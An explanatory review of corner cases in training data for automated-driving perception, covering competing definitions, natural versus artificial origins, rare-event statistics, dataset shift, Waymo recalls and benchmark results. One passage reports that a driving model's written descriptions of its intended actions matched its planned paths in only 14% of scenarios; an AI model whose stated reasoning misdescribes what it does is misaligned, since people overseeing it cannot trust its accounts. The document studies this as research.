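# Natural and artificial corner cases in training data for automated driving

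## What is a corner case, and what makes one natural or artificial?

In automated driving, a corner case is a sample of sensor data or a situation on the road that matters for the driving task and that a given model is expected to handle badly. Possible examples are a person in a yellow raincoat, a snow-covered road, and an animal that nobody thought of when collecting the data. Developers need corner cases to train and test driving systems, but they rarely have enough of them. *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (2021) describes them as infrequent or critical data that are scarce or absent in existing datasets. In *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025), a study of what practitioners need, 58.90% of responses mentioned a lack of diversity in corner cases. One respondent lacked scenes such as a vehicle driving fast through heavy fog at night when a black animal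 crosses the road.

Developers collect such encounters slowly on the road, so they also create them by staging them with physical objects, altering existing recordings or generating images by computer. The machine-learning researchers Florian Heidecker, Maarten Bieshaar and Bernhard Sick therefore sort corner cases by origin. They call a case natural when it comes from a random event or gradual change in the world, and artificial when someone has synthesised or deliberately manipulated the data. They add that a machine-learning model, unlike a person, does not distinguish between the two.

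### Models, data and scores

This section concerns the perception model, which turns the output of cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) into objects, lanes and free space. Instead of writing its rules by hand, developers collect training data, meaning sensor recordings with labels such as "this box is a cyclist" or "these pixels are road", and adjust the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit the labels. A loss function measures how badly the prediction for one sample fits its label, with zero meaning a perfect fit. Training lowers the average loss over the training set. Developers want to lower the average loss over everything the vehicle will ever meet, but nobody can calculate that, so they use the training average as a substitute.

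This works as long as the training data have about the same distribution as the data met on the road, meaning that each kind of sample occurs about as often in both. Houben, Abrecht and colleagues (2021), in *Inspect, Understand, Overcome*, a survey of safety methods for neural networks, call this the classical assumption of machine learning and note that real applications often violate it. Driving datasets reflect where and when they were recorded. KITTI and A2D2 come from Germany, ApolloScape comes from China, and winter scenes are scarce in sets such as BDD100K, which comes from the USA.

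Developers can narrow the mismatch by restricting the operational design domain, the set of conditions (roads, weather, speeds) in which a driving system is meant to work. This domain can be very narrow. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) mention in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* that the existing Level 3 systems of BMW and Daimler, which drive by themselves while a person stands ready to take over, operate only in traffic jams.

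Two scores recur in the literature. Mean intersection over union applies to segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel. For one class it is

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}$$

where TP counts the pixels that the model rightly gives to the class, FP those it wrongly gives to it, and FN those it misses. Suppose a pedestrian covers 100 pixels and the model marks 90 pixels as pedestrian, 80 of them rightly. The score is then 80/(80 + 10 + 20), or about 0.73. The mean runs over classes or, in some papers, over video frames.

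Mean average precision measures how well object detectors perform. These detectors draw boxes around objects and give each box a confidence score. A box is correct if it overlaps sufficiently with a labelled object of the same class. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of labelled objects that it finds. If the data contain ten pedestrians and the detector draws eight boxes, six of them correct, precision is 0.75 and recall is 0.6. Accepting boxes with lower confidence raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall for one class, and mean average precision is the mean of these values across all classes.

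A high value on either score can hide the errors that matter most. Breitenstein (2023) points out in *What Does Really Count* that mean intersection over union treats all pixels in a scene alike, and proposes weighting each pixel by its relevance, including the imminent risk. Without such weights, an error on a patch of distant wall counts as much as an error on an equally large patch of a child directly in front of the car.

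### Corner cases and edge cases

The term "corner case" is older than its use in machine learning. Engineers picture a system's settings as a space with limits, where a single setting at its limit lies on an edge and several at once lie in a corner. The British standards body, BSI, follows this picture in its vocabulary for automated vehicles. BSI's *Edge case* (2022) defines an edge case as a rare but plausible value of a single parameter, while BSI's *Corner case* (2020) defines a corner case as a rare but plausible combination of two or more parameter values. Under these definitions, dense fog alone would be an edge case, and dense fog with a very low sun would be a corner case. Both entries come from older versions of the vocabulary, which has since reached its sixth version with BSI's *Connected and automated mobility CAM vocabulary*. The earliest entry for "corner case", from January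 2020, also required the combination to challenge the system's capabilities, although each value lay within them. BSI dropped that clause within six months, so the definition no longer refers to how the system performs.

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer who has worked on self-driving cars for about 30 years, defined the terms differently in 2019. In his definition, reproduced in Connected Automated Driving's *Padlet Topics to be addressed for edge cases* (2021), an edge case is a rare situation that still needs specific attention in the design, a corner case is a combination of normal operating parameters, and not every corner case is an edge case. More recently, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he counts anything the training data under-represent as an edge case, however common it may be on the road. Examples are heavy parkas in summer, or high-visibility vests if the test fleet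 avoided construction zones. His team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones.

Koopman's later "edge case" is thus close to what most researchers on perception models mean by "corner case". Heidecker, Bieshaar and Sick argue that the older sense, a rare combination of individual parameters, does not fit machine learning. A neural network has too many inputs and internal parameters for anyone to list all such combinations.

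### Four families of definition

Their review of the literature finds no commonly accepted definition, but it does find four groups.

The largest group defines a corner case by erroneous behaviour. Houben and colleagues adopt this definition, calling a corner case an input that makes the learned function behave unexpectedly or incorrectly. Testers can apply this definition without deciding which inputs are unusual. If a change in image contrast alters the steering angle, something is wrong, whether or not such contrast is rare. Houben and colleagues therefore note that a corner case need not be rare, although rare inputs are a good place to look for one.

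Other definitions centre on relevance. *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Bolte, Bär and colleagues, 2019) defines a corner case as a relevant object in a relevant location that a modern driving system cannot predict. An aircraft that suddenly enters the camera image and a pedestrian who behaves erratically far from the vehicle's path do not count, because they are unpredictable but irrelevant to driving. A sudden but predictable event does not count either, because the system can handle it.

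A third line of work starts from novelty and treats corner cases much like outliers or anomalies. Bolte and colleagues explain that a detector trained on enough data from normal traffic will flag only true anomalies as new, whereas one trained on too little will also flag normal scenes that were missing from its training data.

Some researchers define a corner case by information gain, as the sample that would most improve the model if added to the training set. Such a sample need not be rare or dangerous. *Criteria for Uncertainty-based Corner Cases Detection in Instance Segmentation* (Heidecker et al., 2024) uses a decision function for corner cases to select the data added in each round of training. In initial results, this procedure outperformed the baseline.

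### A definition by weighted loss

Heidecker, Bieshaar and Sick combine these strands. On their description, a corner case is relevant for the task, carries high predictive uncertainty, and belongs to a kind of case that would improve the model if training contained more of it. The formal version rests on the expected relevance-weighted loss:

$$\mathbb{E}^{w}_{p}[\,l(h(x),y)\,] = \int w(x,y,c)\; l(h(x),y)\; p(y \mid x)\; dy$$

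Here x is the sample, y a possible true label, h(x) the prediction, l the loss, and p(y | x) the probability of each label given the sample. The weight w measures how much the sample matters in context c, which includes the task and the operational design domain. A relevant sample is a corner case if the smallest value of this quantity over all possible predictions exceeds a threshold τ that the developer sets.

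Suppose a blurred figure is a pedestrian with probability 0.7, and a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right answer a loss of 0. The best answer is "pedestrian", which is wrong with probability 0.3, so the expected loss is 0.3. Suppose also that a sample is a corner case when its weighted loss exceeds a threshold of 1. If the figure is far away and has weight 1, the weighted loss is 0.3 and the sample is ordinary. If the figure is close and has weight 5, the weighted loss is 1.5 and the sample is a corner case. The two samples differ only in their importance for driving, since the image is equally hard to interpret in both. In this example, the sample becomes a corner case at a weight of about 3.3.

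Whether a situation counts as a corner case can depend on the choice of weights. The calculation above gives the nearby figure a weight of 5 whether or not it is a pedestrian. A developer might instead assign 5 if there is a pedestrian and 1 if there is none, since braking unnecessarily is less harmful than failing to brake for a pedestrian. The answer "pedestrian" is then wrong only when the road is empty, which gives a weighted error of 0.3 × 1, and the same figure is no longer a corner case. Both weightings are defensible, so the example supports Schmidt and colleagues' objection that the ambiguity of the relevance weights, together with the dependence on a specific model, makes it hard to identify corner cases this way.

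Strictly, the definition refers to the best possible predictor for each sample. If that predictor used the true probabilities, its loss would reflect only randomness in the data (aleatoric uncertainty), such as whether a startled pedestrian will stop or jump into the road. A model's lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty) would not count, although this is the part that more training data can reduce. In practice the probabilities come from a trained model, so lack of knowledge does count if the model is well calibrated, meaning that it is right about 70% of the time when it gives a probability of 70%. Houben and colleagues report that image classifiers often make highly confident predictions on data unlike their training data. A model that gives 0.99 to a wrong answer has an estimated expected loss of 0.01, and a weight of 5 raises this only to 0.05. A developer will notice the error in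 testing, where the true label is available, but in a moving vehicle the estimated score stays far below the threshold.

### A definition by the training distribution

Schmidt and colleagues do without losses and weights. They start from a real-world scene, which a sensor S maps to an observed sample, for instance a camera image. The labelled samples used in training have an empirical distribution P. A newly observed sample x = S(scene) with label y is a corner case if and only if

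$$P(x, y) \approx 0.$$

The definition no longer depends on the model, so a corner case for one network is a corner case for every other network trained on the same data. It also no longer includes relevance or risk as such. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked car is the textbook example of a dangerous scene, but if the training data included such scenes, Schmidt and colleagues regard the remaining difficulty as one of driving behaviour, not perception. They also point to a contradiction in an earlier taxonomy, which lists a traffic jam as an anomaly even though some systems on sale drive only in traffic jams.

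They distinguish semantic from covariate corner cases. A semantic corner case involves a new object in a familiar setting, such as an airplane on a street for a model trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes that contains neither airplanes nor bad weather. The label and the affected part of the image have near-zero probability, but the image as a whole remains plausible. In a covariate corner case, the objects are familiar but the whole input looks different, as in fog or at night. The image then has near-zero probability, but the label does not.

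Low probability differs from poor performance, and Schmidt and colleagues tested how closely the two are related. They used Cityscapes images with simulated fog at three densities to measure how well a detector could distinguish foggy images from clear ones and how well two segmentation models performed on the foggy images.

| Fog density parameter | Separation of foggy from clear images (AUROC, %) | Mean intersection over union, model P2F (%) | Mean intersection over union, model U3HS (%) |
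|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 67.81 | 75.79 | 58.81 |
| 0.01 | 87.21 | 73.64 | 56.18 |
| 0.02 | 98.50 | 68.49 | 51.89 |

AUROC is the chance that the detector rates a random foggy image as more unusual than a random clear one, so a score of 50 is no better than guessing. Denser fog was easier to detect and reduced the model's performance more, which supports using distance from the training data as a sign that a model may perform badly. But the result covers only three densities of one disturbance, and it does not rule out unfamiliar images that a model handles well or familiar ones that it handles badly.

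That gap affects when a corner case stops being one. Under the distributional definition, data stop being corner cases once they are added to the training set, so rain is no longer a corner case for a model trained in rain. How many rainy images it takes before the probability stops being "approximately zero" remains open. For Heidecker, Bieshaar and Sick, a sample stops being a corner case only when it no longer meets their conditions, which happens once the model can handle it. The two definitions therefore give different answers when training fails. Koopman warns that retraining on an edge case may not fix it, and cites a March 2026 report in *Wired* about a school district that tried, without success, to help train Waymo's robotaxis to stop for school buses. If recordings from that effort went into the training set, the stopped school bus is no longer a corner case under Schmidt and colleagues'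 definition, but it still is one when judged by expected performance.

### Natural and artificial

Heidecker, Bieshaar and Sick list origin as one property of corner cases, alongside others such as novelty, rarity and complexity. A case is natural "if the origin is due to a random event or progressive development". Their examples of progressive development are cars whose design has changed over a century and products that did not exist when developers built the model. A case is artificial if someone has synthesised or deliberately manipulated the data. The manipulation can help or harm the model, and may serve a test or an attack. They concede that an adversarial example, an input altered on purpose so that a model gives a wrong output, might not count as a classic corner case.

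They write that "there is no distinction between natural and artificial" from a machine learning (ML) point of view, because the model simply receives data and most detection models do not distinguish between real and synthetic data. In their view, people do distinguish the two visually, although better image-generation tools are making this harder.

The claim can be read in two ways. The weaker reading is that a perception model has no output for where an image came from, because it was not trained to produce one. This is true of nearly every detector and needs no experiment. The stronger reading is that the model behaves the same on natural and artificial versions of a scene, which does not follow from the weaker one. A synthetic image may carry traces of how it was made in its pixel values, and since a network computes its output from those values, the traces can affect the output even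 when the network has no output for the image's origin. Experiments are needed to determine whether they do.

The formal definitions fit the weaker claim. The weighted loss contains a sample, a label, a loss, a probability, a weight and a threshold, none of which records the sample's origin. A photograph and a rendering with the same pixels, labels and context therefore receive the same score. Origin could affect the score only through the weight, for example if a developer gave zero weight to images of things that cannot happen on a road. That would be a judgement about what is possible, though, so a rendering of a possible accident would keep its full weight.

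In the distributional definition, the condition P(x, y) ≈ 0 also places no restriction on where x comes from, but the preamble does. It requires x to be the output of a sensor applied to a real-world data point, and a fully rendered image has no such point behind it. Taken literally, then, an image that no sensor recorded cannot be a corner case, however improbable it is. Schmidt and colleagues do not apply the definition so strictly. Their own tests use natural recordings of bad weather, but also computed fog, added noise and blocks of white pixels. One could defend this by noting that they describe the target distribution as covering all possible driving scenarios, so a computed image might qualify if some possible scene would have produced the same pixels. This repair is sensible, but whether an image qualifies then depends on fidelity, meaning how closely synthetic data match natural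 data, and crude fog might not match anything a camera could record.

### Hard examples

The distinction between natural and artificial corner cases can be hard to apply to particular cases, but much of the difficulty goes away if one considers separately how the situation arose and how the data arose. Natural data are unaltered sensor recordings of the physical world. Synthetic data come wholly or partly from a renderer, a simulator or a generative model. An artificial corner case can still consist of natural data.

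| Example | How the situation arose | How the data arose | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person printed on an advertising banner | Chance encounter with an ordinary object | Camera recording | Natural corner case, natural data |
| Obstacle that researchers placed on a road | Staged | Camera recording | Artificial corner case, natural data |
| Sticker that someone put on a sign as a joke | Deliberate change to an object, with no model in mind | Camera recording | Artificial by the wording, natural data |
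| Hazard edited into a recorded scene | Never took place | Recording altered afterwards | Artificial corner case, synthetic data |

Heidecker, Bieshaar and Sick give the example of a banner on the side of a car that shows a person. A model for detecting vulnerable road users reports the picture as a person. They remark that the model did nothing wrong in a technical sense, since the picture does show a person. The banner is a natural corner case because the vehicle met it by chance and nobody changed the banner or the model's input image to produce a failure. Someone did design and print the banner on purpose, but almost everything on a road is man-made, and calling all of it artificial would leave only weather, animals and falling trees as natural. Koopman's example of a student standing at a street corner in a T-shirt with a large stop sign printed on it is also natural.

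The banner is also hard to classify under the scheme of Schmidt and colleagues. Pixels that look like a person are common in training data, and so is the label "car", but the two rarely occur together. Their joint probability is therefore close to zero, which makes the sample a corner case. Yet it seems to be neither semantic, since the label is familiar, nor covariate, since the image as a whole is unremarkable.

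When researchers place an obstacle on a road, as in the Lost and Found dataset, a real camera records a real object under real light. Only the reason the object is there is artificial. Houben and colleagues mention constructing or re-enacting scenarios in this way as the manual method of creating corner cases, which is more controllable than automated search but harder to scale. The recording that a model receives contains no information about who put the object there. The claim that models do not distinguish between natural and artificial corner cases is therefore most plausible for this example, at least if the researchers choose objects and positions that also occur by accident.

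The joke sticker fits both definitions. It is artificial because a person deliberately manipulated an object, and natural because it is a random event for the vehicle that drives past. The joke was aimed at other people, so any effect on a model is accidental. The wording includes no rule for such conflicts. Read literally, it makes the sticker artificial, but the sticker behaves like a natural case in one practical respect. A fleet that collects data on public roads will come across joke stickers at a rate that depends on how often people put them up, whereas a sticker that an attacker has optimised against a particular model may never appear in such data.

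Edited images combine natural and artificial content in one frame. *ExceptionDrive* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) inserts hazards such as a collapsed road surface into recorded scenes from the nuScenes dataset, and instructs the editing software to leave the viewpoint, lighting and other traffic unchanged. Most of the image still comes from the camera. The hazard depends on both the inserted patch and the recorded scene, so the patch alone cannot be called the artificial corner case and the rest natural background. Luo and colleagues note that the same vehicle may require the automated car to stop if it blocks the lane, yield if it stands in an intersection, or drive around it if there is room. A fogged version of Lost and Found, used by Schmidt and colleagues, also involves staging, because researchers placed the obstacle before a camera recorded it and software added the fog.

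## How do random events produce corner cases?

A random event can produce a corner case in two ways. A single rare event may occur, such as a mattress falling off a truck, a deer running across a motorway, or lightning striking close enough to overexpose a camera image. Or several ordinary conditions may coincide, such as a low sun, a wet road and a pedestrian in dark clothing stepping off the kerb. A dataset may contain thousands of examples of each condition but none of all three together. Koopman's 2019 definition of a corner case covers only such combinations.

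*Space, Time, and Interaction* (Rösch, Heidecker and colleagues) gives the example of a pedestrian who stops in the middle of the road to tie her shoes. The data may include many people kneeling and many people crossing, but nobody kneeling halfway across. The paper also notes that a car running a red light follows much the same path as one that obeys the rules. Only the state of the traffic light makes the case unusual, so a search through recorded paths alone would miss it.

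It is hard to estimate how often such a combination occurs. Suppose the sun is low in the camera's view for 2% of the distance driven, the road is wet for 10%, and a pedestrian in dark clothing crosses ahead once every 100 km. If the three were independent, they would coincide once every 50,000 km. But they are not independent, since low sun, wet roads and dark coats are all more common in winter. If the road is wet for 20% of the distance driven in low sun, that dependence alone raises the rate to once every 25,000 km. There are also many combinations to consider, since twenty conditions can form 1,140 different groups of three.

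A recall in July 2026 may have involved such a coincidence. Waymo told NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, that its robotaxis might drive at speed into freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says the system may have either wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards or failed to recognise the construction zone. The first explanation requires a construction zone and another hazard on the same stretch of road. Closed lanes were a problem again in November, when Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that some had entered closed freeway lanes and some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

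### Where the cases arise

*An Application-Driven Conceptualization of Corner Cases for Perception in Highly Automated Driving* (Heidecker, Breitenstein and colleagues, 2021) proposed a taxonomy for cameras, lidar and radar. *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (Bogdoll, Guneshka and Zöllner, 2022) reproduces it with three layers and six levels. The driving examples below come from *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021), where they are written almost as instructions for people who want to record such scenes.

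| Layer | Level | Source of the difficulty | Driving example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Hardware | A damaged or faulty sensor | A camera has fallen down and now has dead pixels |
| Sensor | Physical | An outside influence on the measurement | The car turns west at sunset and the sun blinds the camera |
| Content | Domain | A change in the surroundings as a whole | After days of heavy snow, piles of it line the city streets |
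| Content | Object | An unfamiliar object | A bear stands in the middle of a residential street |
| Content | Scene | Familiar objects in an unusual place or number | A storm has brought down a tree onto the street |
| Temporal | Scenario | An unexpected course of events | A person steps onto the road from behind a parked construction trailer |

In the last example, an image taken a second earlier shows only a trailer, so a detector needs a sequence of images to recognise the case. Breitenstein and colleagues rank the levels by how difficult detection is in theory, with the scenario level as the hardest.

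The same event can be a corner case for one sensor and harmless for another. Low sun blinds a camera but has no effect on radar. The taxonomy also lists black cars that disappear from lidar data. *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* therefore suggests that a system which recognises glare could rely more on lidar and radar until the camera recovers.

The taxonomy sorts cases by where the difficulty arises, which does not indicate how rare they are. For example, Breitenstein and colleagues include overtaking a cyclist, which is potentially dangerous but happens every day. The taxonomy also has no obvious place for combinations. Low sun belongs to the physical level, a wet road to the domain level and a pedestrian who suddenly steps out to the scenario level, but the difficulty may come from all three at once.

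*Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* also mentions a method layer for failures that come from the model's own limits, such as gaps in its training data. These failures can occur without an unusual event.

### Why recorded data miss them

Suppose an event occurs on average once per million kilometres, and each kilometre has the same small chance of containing it. The probability that a recording of d kilometres contains no such event is

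$$(1-10^{-6})^{d} \approx e^{-d/1{,}000{,}000}$$

For 500,000 km this gives exp(−0.5), or about 61%, and for 3 million km exp(−3), or about 5%. A recording of 3 million km will still contain only three examples on average, and a developer who wants a hundred should expect to drive 100 million km. Very few organisations have driven that far. One is Waymo, whose figure of 170 million driverless miles (about 274 million km) appears in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026).

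Rare events are quite common when taken together. If there are 1,000 kinds of event that each occur once per million kilometres, a car will meet one of them about every 1,000 km. A recording of 500,000 km will contain about 500 rare events, yet about 607 of the 1,000 kinds will be missing from it. Engineers call this large collection of rare events a long tail. Further driving adds new kinds more and more slowly, because an increasing share of the events are repeats.

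The formula also assumes that events are spread evenly, but many cluster. A storm can flood dozens of streets in one afternoon, while a fleet in a dry city may record nothing similar for years. Suppose the average rate is still once per million km, but the encounters come in groups of ten. The groups then occur once per 10 million km, and the chance that 3 million km contain none rises from 5% to exp(−0.3), or about 74%. Developers can therefore gain more by recording in other places and seasons than by driving the same roads for longer.

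### How developers find rare cases in recordings

Large fleets record rare events, but they also record far more ordinary driving than people can watch. The simplest remedy is a trigger, a rule that makes the car save a recording or marks a passage in stored logs. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo applied such rules to stored logs. Software had already labelled objects, tracks, map features and predicted movements in the logs, and the researchers wrote rules to search these labels for situations in 11 categories. The situations include a cyclist losing control nearby, an animal on the road and an emergency vehicle blocking the way. The researchers also used Gemini, Google's multimodal model, to search for scenes with particular unusual objects.

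In a case study of 6,391,012 miles of logs, this search kept 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. Human reviewers accepted 30% of the selected material, leaving about 0.03% of the total, or about one mile in 3,100. The search was therefore often wrong about what it kept, and the review does not show how many rare cases were in the 99.9% the search discarded. The 0.03% covers all categories together, so any one kind of event can be much rarer.

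Rules find only the corner cases that someone has thought of. Novelty scores are meant to find others by measuring how far a sample departs from ordinary data. One method that Breitenstein and colleagues describe trains a network to compress and reconstruct images of normal traffic. The network tends to reconstruct unfamiliar objects poorly, so the difference between the original and the reconstruction serves as the score. For events that unfold over time, a network predicts the next video frame, and software compares the prediction with the frame the camera recorded.

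Counting is another way to score novelty. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) describes a method that lists the elements in each image, gives high rarity values to those that appear in few images, and adds up the values to score the image. A correction for the number of objects prevents a crowded but ordinary street from scoring highly. This works for a single rare event, such as a bear in the street. It works less well for coincidences. If low sun, wet roads and pedestrians are each common, they all receive low values, and their sum does not reflect how rarely they occur together.

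To find coincidences, developers need to record conditions and count how often they occur together. In *Context Information for Corner Case Detection in Highly Automated Driving*, Heidecker, Susetzky and colleagues (2023) added labels to the BDD100K images for time of day, wet or dry road, dirt on the windshield and other conditions. A developer can then count the night images that also show a wet road and a dirty windshield. This works only if the labels include the condition that matters, and some conditions, such as clothing colour, may be missing.

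In active learning, developers train a model on the labelled data they have, run it on unlabelled recordings, and send the samples it is least certain about to human labellers before training it again. This saves labelling effort, and *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* cites its use for weather-related cases. But active learning can miss errors that the model makes with high confidence.

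More recently, developers have begun to give whole clips to models that process both images and text. *nuReasoning* (2026) uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to rate 30-second clips from the front camera, sampled at one image per second, from 1 to 10. Routine driving scores 1 or 2, unusual conditions that do not affect the car's behaviour score 3 or 4, and extremely rare events with an imminent risk of collision or a highly atypical hazard score 9 or 10. A clip counts as valuable only if the unusual element clearly changes what the car does, for example by making it brake, swerve or wait.

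This requirement removes many harmless oddities, such as a strange sculpture beside the road. It also excludes clips in which the car passes a hazard without changing its behaviour because its perception model missed the hazard, even though these clips would be especially useful for improving the model. Developers could search for these cases separately, for instance by comparing the car's path with what a human driver would have done.

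### Datasets of natural corner cases

Some researchers have published collections of such recordings. WOD-E2E, the dataset from Waymo's search, contains 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each, with images from eight cameras. Xu and colleagues give the total as about 12 hours, although 4,021 20-second segments would last about 22 hours. They divide the segments into 2,037 for training, 479 for validation and 1,505 for testing.

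To check that its data were unusual, WOD-E2E had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the rarity of scenes in several driving datasets from 0 to 100. WOD-E2E scored highest throughout, and its rarest tenth averaged about 93. This supports the selection, but the check is not fully independent because Gemini had also helped find some of the scenes.

The dataset tests planning, which here means choosing a path for the next five seconds. Human raters scored three paths for each scene from 0 to 10. A model's path gets the same score as a rated path if the two are close enough at three and five seconds, and the score falls quickly outside that margin. At speeds of 11 m/s or more, the sideways margin at three seconds is 1 m. A path that is 1.2 m to the side of one rated 10, but otherwise within the margin, scores 10 × 0.1^0.2, or about 6.3, at three seconds. The final score averages the scores at both times and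 cannot fall below 4, so a model that turns right where every rated path turns left still gets 4.

Xu and colleagues report that a model called Poutine came first with a score of 7.986, followed by UniPlan with 7.779. The scale effectively starts at 4, so these scores look better than they are. On a separate internal test set, the researchers found that training on the few thousand rare clips raised a simple model's score only slightly, from 7.14 to 7.22. Adding more cameras then raised it by another 0.08.

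A newer collection, KITScenes LongTail, contains 1,000 scenarios that researchers recorded over two years in cities, in suburbs and on highways. In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) selected road closures, accidents, construction zones, night driving, bad weather and overtaking at more than 100 km/h. They judge rarity against existing datasets, so they include night driving even though it is common on the road. In nuScenes, driving straight ahead and ordinary turns make up about 90% of manoeuvres.

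They score a planned path against several possible manoeuvres and also measure its average distance from a reference path. These are some of the results for models that had not been trained on the dataset:

| Model | Type | Manoeuvre score (higher is better) | Distance from reference path (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Driving model without written reasoning | 3.29 | 10.90 |
| AutoVLA | Driving model with written reasoning | 3.13 | 22.12 |
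| Gemini 3.6 Flash | General-purpose model | 4.18 | 4.31 |
| Alpamayo 2 | Driving model with written reasoning | 5.06 | 2.51 |

Wagner and colleagues conclude that models which write out their reasoning before acting cope better with rare situations. That holds for the best of these models, but one of them, AutoVLA, did worse than UniAD on both measures. Alpamayo 2, the best model tested, scored just above 5, and the researchers associate scores between 3 and 5 with plans that ignore the instruction or choose the wrong speed. Working out how much of the difficulty comes from rarity would also require the same models' scores on ordinary scenes recorded with the same cameras.

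The study also compared the actions the models described in writing with the paths they planned. Alpamayo 2 carried out all the actions it had described in only 14% of scenarios. When the description and the path disagreed, the described actions usually scored better. Wagner and colleagues argue that deciding what to do in rare situations has replaced perception as the main bottleneck in automated driving. Their results fit this view, because an appropriate written plan suggests that the model had detected at least some of what mattered in the scene.

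### A flooded road in San Antonio

A recall from spring 2026 also involved a hazard that the car had detected. On 20 April, an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove on. WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026) reports that floodwater from Salado Creek in San Antonio swept the car away and that crews recovered it four days later. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles.

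The event was rare because it combined heavy rain, water deep enough to stop a car, and a road with a fairly high speed limit. The recall concerns only these faster roads. Wet roads and shallow puddles are common, and a car that stopped for every one would be of little use. But water a metre deep may look similar on the surface to water a few centimetres deep.

Floods like this are very rare per kilometre driven, but they were less rare in San Antonio that month. WPXI reports that another empty Waymo car had to be pulled from high water in the same city on 4 April. The simple formula leaves out this clustering. Six months earlier, Xu and colleagues had already listed flooded roads among the abnormal road conditions to look for in Waymo's logs.

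On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to restrict where and when its cars could operate if there was a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. NHTSA described this as an interim remedy, with the permanent one still in development. The restriction made cars less likely to encounter such a flood, but did not address what they would do if they encountered one.

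## How does gradual change in the world produce corner cases?

Roads change in lasting ways as companies introduce new kinds of vehicle, manufacturers redesign cars, authorities replace signs and move lanes, and people change what they wear. A perception model does not change after training unless its developer updates it, so the road increasingly differs from the model's training data. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, call this "distributional shift over time". They also count ageing sensors among its causes, since a worn camera may produce a hazier image of an unchanged street.

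Not every change causes a dangerous error. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of a new road sign that requires drivers to stop. If the model mistakes it for an older sign that also requires stopping, the car still stops.

E-scooters are a harder case. COCO, a widely used image collection with 80 object classes, has no class for e-scooter riders. Apurv, Tian and Sherony (2021) report in *Detection of E-scooter Riders in Naturalistic Scenes* that a detector trained on COCO labels them as persons. A car should avoid both pedestrians and riders, but the label can affect how the software predicts their movement. Rasch and Pai (2026) point out in *MicroVision* that a rider can look like a pedestrian from afar and travel as fast as a cyclist. If the software assumes a walking speed of 5 km/h for anything labelled "person", a rider doing 20 km/h will be about 8 m further along than predicted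 after two seconds.

### Three kinds of shift

*Shift Happens* (2021) defines dataset shift as any change in the joint distribution of inputs x and labels y. This distribution can be split in two ways:

$$P(x,y) = P(y \mid x)\,P(x) = P(x \mid y)\,P(y)$$

*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) lists three main types of shift, which differ in the factor that changes.

| Type | What changes | What stays the same | Driving example |
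|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x), the mix of images | P(y given x), the right label for a given image | A model trained in daylight receives night images |
| Label shift, or prior probability shift | P(y), how common each class is | P(x given y), what each class looks like | A rental company triples its fleet of identical e-scooters |
| Concept shift | P(y given x), the right label for a given image | In the simplest case P(x), the mix of images | A city opens a bus lane to cars without repainting it, so the same image now shows free space |

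*Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a covariate shift experiment with BDD100K in which a detector trained on daytime images performed much worse at night. The paper calls label shift and concept shift insufficiently explored.

Developers can sometimes correct label shift without retraining by using Bayes' theorem. Suppose one person in 100 rode an e-scooter in the training data, and now one in ten does. The odds have risen from 1:99 to 1:9, a factor of 11. If the model gives a blurred figure a 20% chance of being a rider, the odds are 0.25. Multiplying by 11 gives 2.75, which is a probability of about 73%. This works only if the model was trained with a class for riders and its probabilities are well calibrated.

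Concept shift is harder to correct because the relationship between image and label has changed in an unknown way. Heidecker, Bieshaar and Sick use the term more loosely, applying it to a road that is suddenly covered with snow. Under the definitions above, this is covariate shift, because the correct label for the snow-covered road is still "road".

### Lasting and seasonal change

*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) distinguishes four patterns of change over time. In sudden drift, the new state replaces the old one at a precise moment, as when a new traffic rule takes effect. In gradual drift, the old and new states coexist while the new one becomes more common, as with e-scooters among bicycles. Incremental drift passes through intermediate states, as car design does from one model year to the next. In recurrent drift, an earlier state returns.

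The seasons are the standard example of recurrence. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) treats them as a cycle with incremental drift from each season to the next. In a perfect cycle, this January's data have the same distribution as last January's, so a developer can prepare for seasonal change by recording for a full year, as Rasch and Pai did in Gothenburg from July 2024 to June 2025. Past recordings cannot prepare a model for types of vehicle that do not exist yet.

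A single year of data cannot separate seasonal change from lasting change. Suppose a fleet counts 200 e-scooter riders in January and 1,000 in July. The rise could be seasonal, lasting or both. If the fleet counts 300 the following January and 1,500 the following July, comparing the same month across years shows growth of 50% a year, and comparing months within each year shows five times as many riders in July as in January.

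### A change in the world or a gap from the start

A model may also perform poorly because its training data never matched the place where it drives. Heidecker, Bieshaar and Sick assign this mismatch, which arises because training covers only part of reality, to the deployment level of their taxonomy. They assign changes in the world, which have a before and an after, to a separate domain level. They note that the effect is identical, although the origins may differ. Abrecht and colleagues similarly distinguish shift over time from "domain mismatch", which also covers differences between cameras and between natural and synthetic data.

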